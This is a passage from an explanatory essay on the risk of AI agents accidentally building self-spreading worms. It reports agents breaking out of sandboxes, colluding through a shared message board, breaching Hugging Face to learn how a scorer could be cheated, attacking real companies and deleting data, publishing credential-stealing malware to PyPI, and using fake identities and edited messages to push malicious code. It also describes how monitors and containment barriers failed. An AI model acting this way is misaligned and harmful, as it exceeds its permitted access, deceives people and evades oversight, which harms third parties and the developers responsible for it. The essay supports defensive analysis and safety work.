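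Suppose a worm has to ask the model 300 questions to break into an unfamiliar device, and each answer is 500 tokens long. At 0.39 tokens per second, generating those 150,000 tokens would take about four and a half days. The boxes would then have captured one more device, and they would need 15 to run a second copy of the model. Identical devices would go faster, because the worm could reuse the same attack. But a worm that does this spreads much like an ordinary worm, and needs the slow model only when it meets an unfamiliar kind of device.

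The only end-to-end test that 华尔街见闻 describes used eight cloud machines on an isolated network, not household devices. Zhou and Freeman had GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model, spread an 8-billion-parameter model across the machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the fifth. They had removed some of the security steps that a real attack would have to overcome, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

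No small model has yet spread itself across household devices, even in a laboratory. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it hadn't shown a rogue AI spreading across such devices in the real world. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Spreading across real devices may take longer.

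They also found that when each copy passed on notes about the problems it had solved, the success rate for getting the model running rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. The slow pace is therefore less reassuring, because an outbreak that lasted for months could get better at spreading even if the model never changed.

Zhou and Freeman also estimated what an existing botnet could do. Kimwolf, which criminals built mainly from TV boxes, infected about 2 million devices. In groups of 15, these devices could run roughly 133,000 copies of the model at once, but their total computing power would only equal that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, far less than a single large data centre has.

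### What would hold it back

Security experts pointed out how artificial Air and colleagues' tests were. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that the results might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. This is a fair criticism of all the replication tests so far. Lin and colleagues' test on a live network partly addresses it, but their agent only had to break in, not copy itself.

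Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also cites experts who said that modern models are too big to move around unnoticed. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B is 54 gigabytes, about 140 million times the size of Slammer. Copying it takes at least seven minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second office network, and about six hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. So size alone wouldn't stop a worm from spreading within a company, but monitoring software would have a lot of traffic to notice.

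The size of the model matters less if most copies of the worm don't include it. In Guan and colleagues' design, only machines with suitable chips need the model, and the rest receive a much smaller program. Those smaller copies still have to send queries across the network. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide this traffic or its other activity, and they warn that an attacker could add one.

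Accidental code wouldn't hide either, but anyone monitoring it can't assume it will stay as its makers wrote it. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote parts of itself to get round security controls on the simulated machines, although nobody had told it to improve its own code. The researchers therefore kept the controls that confined it outside those machines, where it couldn't change them.

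Frequent mistakes slow these systems down too, but they could also cause damage. Nobody gave the systems in these tests a destructive payload, so the tests don't measure the harm such a worm would do. But the worm would have administrator rights on many machines and would write new code for each one. Some of that code would be wrong, and a wrong command run with those rights can delete files or stop a computer from starting. A system that fails in half its attempts might break many machines without infecting them.

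All of these limits apply to worms that need an AI model to keep spreading, and the office agent's update program doesn't need one. Writing that program would be routine for current models if Anthropic's unaudited claim that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code is even roughly right. But the program can't devise a new attack if its passwords and its one exploit don't work on a machine.

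## What have AI agents done to real computers that nobody asked for?

In 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests broke into the systems of real organisations, stole passwords and data, and put a malicious program on the public internet. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone real. The damage seems to have been small, and nobody has reported that any of the agents' programs copied itself between machines.

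### The attack on Hugging Face

The biggest case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally restrict hacking.

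Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that can't solve a task by permitted means has to give up or cheat, and these models rarely gave up.

The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they all fetched software from the same internal server and found they could leave messages on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its team of three spent six days at OpenAI. The team found that an agent with an impossible task had started the main message board on 8 July, and that more than 50 were using it within a few hours. By 13 July,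 about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 active on it during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they thought the automatic scorer would read their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. So they went to Hugging Face to look for records of the test that might show how the scorer worked. METR considers this a bigger motive than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's explanation fits better, since many of the agents already believed their tasks had no solution. As far as METR knows,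 OpenAI had never turned on the check that worried them, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Under either explanation, the attack was a harmful shortcut. METR found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others and because they thought the findings would be useful. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts.

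The agents got into Hugging Face with its users' access keys, which anyone could find online, and then exploited flaws in its systems. They first ran their own commands there on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one "worker", a unit that processes datasets, to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 workers in all and took more access keys, private data and four private collections of source code.

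One agent also wrote a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The agents installed it on Hugging Face's workers, creating a botnet that nobody had asked for. Amodei extrapolated from this incident when he warned of a botnet across the whole internet, but this one was tiny. As OpenAI describes it, the program only ran commands, so the agents had to exploit a flaw in Hugging Face's software again to add another worker.

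Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they got in. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data were safe.

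On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its internal systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face access keys in files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those keys because of the attack. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after the first break-in.

By then the attack was long over. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the agents had learned little about the scorer. This partly supports Rob Lee's argument that a swarm of AI agents can be controlled because it stops when the computers running it stop. But nobody at OpenAI ended the runs to stop the attack, since nobody there knew about it.

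### The warning signs

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The first came in May, during training. An agent needed a file of protein data that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the software server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used the server to get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed around the same time.

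On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to a hacking test but advised that it didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents generated so much traffic that the software server failed. The Morris worm did the same kind of harm to thousands of computers.

OpenAI investigated the failure and found that agents had given themselves administrator rights on the server. It took the server offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. The incident responders hadn't realised that there was a message board or why it mattered, and a new board appeared the next day.

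Some of what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems was closer to a virus than anything they did at Hugging Face. Beginning on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted piece of software in a shared store with its own version. It did this to get one particular computer to run the new version, which would help it complete its task, but any other computer that requested the software might have received it too. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind before they were stopped, and used them to regain administrator control.

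### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of the runs. In each of the six, Claude had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. The instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

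Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate among runs with a working internet connection is probably higher, because the total includes every run in which Claude could conceivably have got online.

In one of the three cases, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it in four runs. It took access keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic later reported, after a more thorough assessment, that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records. This is the only one of these incidents in which an agent is known to have destroyed a victim's data.

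In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic at first took this as a hopeful sign about its newer models. But when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record, the model usually went on attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Claude got in through weak passwords, pages that should have been private, and other basic mistakes that many organisations make, rather than through elite exploits. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so one may have gone unnoticed for about three months. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing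 to abandon its task.

### A malicious program on 15 computers

The remaining case, involving Claude Mythos 5, may be the closest thing so far to accidental malware. In the fictional company's files, Claude found instructions for new programmers to install a package (ready-made software) from PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, but no package of that name existed. Claude reasoned that the fictional company's computers would install one if it published it, so it wrote a package that stole passwords and access keys, then published it on the real PyPI.

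Claude needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real computers downloaded the finished package and ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and Claude used access keys stolen from that computer to get into the company's live database.

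The program Anthropic describes stole information but didn't copy itself. It wasn't a virus in either the everyday or the narrow sense, because all 15 computers got it from PyPI rather than from one another. Corgea, a security company, thinks a known malicious package is probably Claude's, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. That package also steals secrets when someone installs it.

The number of victims therefore depended on how many computers installed the package while it was available. If each infected computer had instead infected others at Code Red's early rate of 1.8 an hour, the 15 would have grown to about 120,000 in five hours, provided there were enough vulnerable machines.

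PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, according to Anthropic's first account. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary on a company's blog, says the later assessment put it at about 90 minutes. Removal ended the spread at once because the package was available from only one place. A worm would have been harder to stop. Anthropic played no part in stopping the package, and Claude was already preparing another when the run reached its time limit.

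noze also reports that Anthropic believes all 15 computers belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to see what they do. If so, the package reached no ordinary users. That isn't surprising, since its name came from a made-up document and nobody else had a reason to look for it. A package with a more popular name might have reached many more people in the same hour.

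Claude wrote code to steal passwords because the exercise it was in required it to attack someone. An agent installing office software would have no such reason, so this case is closer to a weapon that hits the wrong target than to the office update.

### Did Claude know the network was real?

Early in the run, Claude reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. In July Anthropic largely accepted that Claude had believed this, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

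In September it withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the models showed "biased reasoning", because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", because they continued their task even when this could do harm. Its critic Nathan Calvin seems to have been referring to this change of position.

When Mythos 5 saw the computer outputs from the run one at a time, without the rest of the run, it judged that 79 per cent of them came from real systems, according to noze. During the run itself, it recognised signs of a real system in only 1 per cent of its actions.

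That comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because Claude's instructions said there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt signs of a connection. A second experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic changed the record to make it clearer that the network was real, and reran the model from there. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence of a real network was unmistakable.

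An agent can therefore mistake a real network for a test partly through honest error and partly because the mistake lets it continue its task. Telling an agent that the network is real won't be enough to stop it if it would attack anyway. The incident was an accident either way, because nobody at Anthropic wanted to harm the security company, but it looks more like a harmful shortcut than a simple malfunction.

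### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI had an incident of its own in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations.

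Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because most of them came from one agent's long campaign. That agent left accounts and files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with public messages telling other agents how to use them. Later agents found the accounts and files and used them.

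In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, as NotPetya did through Ukrainian accounting software. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent people messages and files containing malicious code, and hid instructions for other AI systems to find and follow.

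The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security monitor detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but it thinks several attempts nearly succeeded and failed because a person was paying attention. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project would have distributed it to its users. This kind of attack can reach many computers without a highly sophisticated exploit.

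### How far did each case get?

| Case | Task given | Boundary crossed | Code or files left behind | Copied itself onward | Damage | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Break into test software through a set flaw | Left the sandbox and entered Hugging Face | Control program on Hugging Face's workers | None reported | Data, access keys and source code taken | Hugging Face within 2 days, OpenAI after 9 |
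| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a flag on a fictional network | Attacked a real company of the same name | None reported | None reported | Data taken, records deleted | In Anthropic's July search |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find a flag on a fictional network | Published malware on PyPI | The package | None reported | Access to a security company's database | PyPI's systems within 60 to 90 minutes, Anthropic in its July search |
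| Anthropic's research model | Find a flag on a fictional network | Broke into an unrelated company's system | None reported | None reported | Unauthorised access | In Anthropic's July search |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Find a flag on a fictional network | Broke into outside systems | None reported | None reported | Unauthorised access | After about 7 months |
| AISI's agents, July | Solve a hacking challenge | Targeted real people and projects | Accounts, messages and files on GitHub | No, but later agents reused them | No real harm found | Within 3 days |

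None of these cases involved self-copying code, which is the first step from an ordinary task to a catastrophe. But the agents did reach computers outside their tests. OpenAI's agents broke out, while Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake and AISI had opened one on purpose.

The attacks didn't spread widely. Hugging Face's 41 workers belonged to one company, and the 15 computers that ran Claude's package each downloaded it separately. The attacks also did limited damage, although the agents at Hugging Face had enough access to do much more. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

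The last link, failing to stop the code in time, is the most worrying. In three of the cases, outsiders or their automatic systems were the first to stop the activity: Hugging Face, PyPI and the open-source maintainer. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents had attacked anyone. In that time, a worm as slow as the one Guan and colleagues tested, which doubled about every 1.6 days, could have spread from one machine to about 50.

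### Whose agent was it?

Attribution was hard even in the best-documented case. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but learned whose it was only when OpenAI found the stolen keys. If OpenAI hadn't kept those files, both companies might have kept investigating the same attack separately. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't know anything had happened to them.

The list of known cases is probably incomplete. It mostly consists of incidents that AI developers and testers found in their own records. Anthropic missed one in its first search, then checked about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. A smaller company, or a customer running an agent on its own computers, might never check its records for incidents.

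The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' new tools. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim reported it to law enforcement before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. AISI's incident also came to light through a government body with no product to sell.

### Near misses, or badly designed tests?

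OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. There is a good case that all the incidents were failures of test design, because in each one people told an agent to hack something and either switched off safeguards or ran the test without them.

Agents in ordinary use face safeguards that these agents didn't, and both companies say those safeguards would have made a large difference. OpenAI found that with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely. The companies ran these checks themselves, after they knew what to look for.

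One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack takes a darker view, calling it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary tasks in OpenAI's training. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked documents because it had no internet access, so it tried to break through the software server to reach them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time.

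Nobody had asked either agent to hack anything, and both behaved much like the office agent. The agent in the social media case also received a reward for completing its task, which made it more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. However, both agents were working in a training environment, and one failed to get out.

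In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But agents also took unapproved actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Newer models may be less inclined to do this. When Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement may not carry over to real systems, because the exercise was a simulation and the models' output identified it as one before they did anything harmful.

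AI agents have taken harmful shortcuts through strangers' computers several times. Calling these incidents near misses for a self-spreading virus would overstate them, because none of the agents needed self-copying code. OpenAI's agents had hundreds of others to help them, and Claude needed only one target to install its package.

An agent working alone on a task that spans thousands of machines would have more reason to write such code, and nobody has reported a comparable test of that situation. METR's investigation also didn't cover whether the agents at Hugging Face would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to study that question after future incidents, and to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour.

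## Would skilled security experts foresee it and prevent it?

Security experts warned about this kind of accident before any AI system could have caused one, and they can contain a worm they know about. They are much worse at predicting which weakness an AI agent will use. In 2026, specialist teams failed to keep agents inside the teams' test environments.

The argument for relying on these experts has four premises:

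1. An AI system that could write a catastrophic worm needs strong hacking skills, and developers can't build or measure those skills without security experts.
2. Security experts know about worms, including the ones that got out of hand.
3. They will therefore isolate such a system, test it and monitor it.
4. A catastrophe would require the isolation, the tests and the monitoring all to fail, which is very unlikely.

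Ernest Davis told AI Impacts that engineers in every field design for failure, and that the way to stop AI systems from doing harm through bad design is to build in the same sort of safety features. He didn't think it was especially difficult to give an AI an off switch that it can't block. But he allowed that switching a system off might be very disruptive, for example if it ran the power grid, and that malicious people might deliberately build one without an off switch.

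The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a 2023 blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that we would see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. The line seems to come from his 2018 book. He based it on a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines to appear well before any really dangerous ones, and merely annoying machines before those.

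But according to the same post, AI and robots are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw defeats every system of the same type. A class break may come without gradual warning, because all the machines with the flaw become vulnerable on the day somebody finds it.

An expert can foresee that agents will escape from sandboxes without knowing how the next one will do it. Even an expert who knows how may lack the time or authority to prevent it. But some precautions work against failures that nobody has thought of, as when a computer is safe from every network worm because it has no network connection.

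### Did the experts see it coming?

Many experts foresaw the risk. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says security researchers knew agents might break out of sandboxes before it happened in July 2026. His group at Harvard had published a paper the previous year on hardware and software to make escapes harder. In *A new AI-powered computer worm*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who is sceptical of the replication tests but calls the Toronto researchers' worm "an important warning sign rather than a surprise".

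OpenAI had also foreseen the general problem. According to its incident report, it had designed its sandbox controls to guard against unauthorised outside connections and against network activity that staff couldn't see or trace. In July, the controls failed to prevent either.

However, some people thought the researchers were worrying about science fiction, and Mickens says his group was still hearing this in 2025. The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* reports that Joshua Saxe, who used to lead Meta's work on AI security, thinks people in cybersecurity still aren't taking AI worms seriously enough.

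Expert warnings also tend to focus on attackers. In AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the computer engineer Varun Chandrasekaran says that Anthropic's findings were unsurprising, but that people using AI to hack better are currently a bigger threat than AI systems going rogue. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, stresses that a human launches the worm. That was true of his experiment, but a human also launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, without wanting them to attack it. A defender who looks only for hostile people might miss such an attack.

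The events at OpenAI partly support Schneier and Brooks. Annoying behaviour did come before dangerous behaviour. Agents were leaving each other notes on the software server 60 days before any of them ran a command at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's first security alert came 14 days before that command. But the warning came weeks ahead rather than years, and the people who saw it didn't realise how serious it was.

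Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compared the attack to the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab". He asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law.

### Predicting the particular failure

When OpenAI's staff found in early July that agents had taken control of the software server, they responded as experts should. They took the server offline, withdrew the shared access key that the agents had exploited, blocked the weak points they had found, and reported a flaw to the server's maker. But the day after testing resumed, agents were exchanging messages by a new method that the repairs didn't cover, and they soon got onto the internet through another flaw that nobody had known about.

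Experts can't list every way a large system can fail, because many failures depend on combinations of parts. A system with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. OpenAI says accidental security gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. The person making each change may have no reason to think about security.

AI agents can help experts search for these combinations. In September one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services.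 They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They didn't find a way to reach the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI's staff didn't have to think of every failure, because their agents found some, and the company says it fixed these before training resumed. This is some of the best evidence that experts can prevent an accident, but such a search can't show how many flaws remain. In a separate review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses at OpenAI. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs.

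Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40 per cent. If its eight flaws are also 40 per cent of the total, there are 8/0.4 = 20 flaws. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

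Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's programmers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they didn't release a new version at the time, so people using the existing version still had the flaw.

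The security experts Goldman interviewed describe the same difficulty more generally. Gary McGraw, who runs a research institute on AI security, says that most security professionals know what they should be doing but lack the money. Ari Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, thinks money may not be the main problem, because most organisations already know of more weaknesses than they can fix and struggle to work out which ones matter.

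### Containing a worm on purpose

The Toronto experiment is a good example of experts preventing an accident. Guan and colleagues knew they were building a worm, so they planned for it to try to get out. They put four independent barriers where it couldn't change them:

- Filters blocked outgoing traffic from the simulated machines by default.
- A store of saved software gave the worm something that looked like the internet, so that it could install what it needed.
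- A separate block stopped the laboratory's own servers, including that store, from connecting to the outside.
- A cryptographic check prevented the worm from running by accident anywhere except in the test environment.

Another program continuously checked that these barriers were working and repaired them if they weren't.

OpenAI had also given its agents an internal source of software so they wouldn't need to contact the internet directly. But the server providing the software could reach the internet, so agents that exploited the server could too. The Toronto team had blocked that route.

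Before releasing the paper, they also consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They left out technical details that would help someone build a similar worm, and they plan to share the code only with researchers who pass a vetting process. Much of this had no precedent, and Guan and colleagues say research of this kind needed new procedures. They want reviewers to assess the containment of such experiments separately from the science, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. At present, a less careful team could skip most of these precautions.

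The Toronto team also had an easier job than OpenAI. It had to contain one program on 33 simulated machines, and that program used a model that fits on a single chip. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents with much stronger models, on research systems it was also using for other work.

| Precaution | Guan and colleagues | OpenAI before the July attack | OpenAI's new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
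| Access to the internet | None, with saved software instead | Indirect, through a software server | None for high-risk work, apart from saved material |
| Network barriers | Several, beyond the worm's reach | Agents could get round them through the server | Two separate layers |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks on the barriers | Network alerts, with little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research | Programs that read agents' reasoning and actions |
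| Response to a serious alert | Automatic repair of the barriers | Staff advised that the test needn't stop | Staff must pause it unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes |

Several barriers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. If each of four barriers has a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 tests. Now suppose that in one test in 100 a single problem, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all of them. The chance of total failure is then

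0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 1 per cent,

or about 100 times higher. Making each barrier stronger would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared problem.

Isolation and monitoring are not independent safeguards if an agent can use one break-in to get past both. Axios reports that on 19 July agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including access keys for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The tool still raised the alarm that day.

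### What changed after July

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It later delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. An 11-day training pause in September was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company now trains and tests its most advanced models in offline environments, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

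OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It reached this conclusion after it knew what the agents had done. Still, the claim is plausible, since METR found that the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

Under the new rules, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Pausing within an hour would be fast enough to stop an agent that spreads as slowly as the Toronto worm, but not a fixed program like Slammer, which infected most of its targets within ten minutes.

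These precautions are substantial, but most of them came after a failure. OpenAI published its plan for better containment on 26 August, and the next escape came less than four weeks later, possibly before the company had finished carrying out the plan. OpenAI says it contained that incident, which would be a clear improvement on its nine-day delay in July.

Anthropic has concentrated on helping others fix their software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it initially gave its Mythos model only to companies with critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in that software. In October 2026 it announced that it would also send engineers and AI models to help protect power grids and water systems. Repairing flaws protects against accidental worms as well as deliberate attacks, because neither can exploit a flaw that has been fixed.

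### Who checks everyone else's agents?

Building a very capable agent takes security experts, but people without security expertise can use it. An office manager who asks an agent to install an update by Monday may know nothing about worms and may not think to ask how the agent plans to do it.

Experts can build safeguards into the product. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second AI model reviews risky actions before its coding agent carries them out. The reviewing model can block an action or require the user to confirm it. In OpenAI's early tests, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked from the Hugging Face attack. But if the office manager has to approve a program that "updates neighbouring machines", he will probably say yes. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computers has only the safeguards they set up themselves.

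Even at software companies, people are reviewing less of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing about twice as many changes as before, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all changes as AI-written. Managers' output rose the most when they started using AI, by about 86 per cent, apparently because it let people who had written little code contribute more.

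The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Many human reviewers approved changes without comment, and the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

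| Per 100 changes at the earlier rate | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |

On these figures, people commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes got no human review.

Code quality doesn't seem to have suffered. The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed roughly flat and even fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers were missing many more bugs. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that the measure misses some defects and outages. The data also come from only one company, where they describe conditions as unusually favourable to AI.

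The flat rate is only slightly reassuring about catastrophic accidents. If one change in 100,000 contained a fault that could start a disastrous outbreak, the company's whole record would contain about two such faults. Even if somebody noticed both, they would have no visible effect on the share of changes that developers undo. The office program would also pass this test while it ran only on the company's own computers.

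Human attention has declined at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on changes without traceable AI use. AI developers presumably employ more people who understand AI risks than most companies do, but those people still have to look at the code to spot a problem in it.

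Competition makes thorough checking harder. Mickens says these problems require careful work, which conflicts with the "breakneck speed" at which AI companies want to move. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes accept a delay, at least after a public failure. A company that hasn't had such a failure may find a delay harder to justify.

Shorter testing is most likely to miss rare failures. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in about one test run in 23,500. At that rate, it would take about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one break-in. Halving the number of runs to release a model sooner would reduce the chance to about 78 per cent. Somebody would also have to read the records to notice a break-in, and Anthropic didn't discover the ones in its tests until it searched for them.

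### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would eventually have serious accidents however good their operators were. He developed the idea after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way a system is built, not because they happen often.

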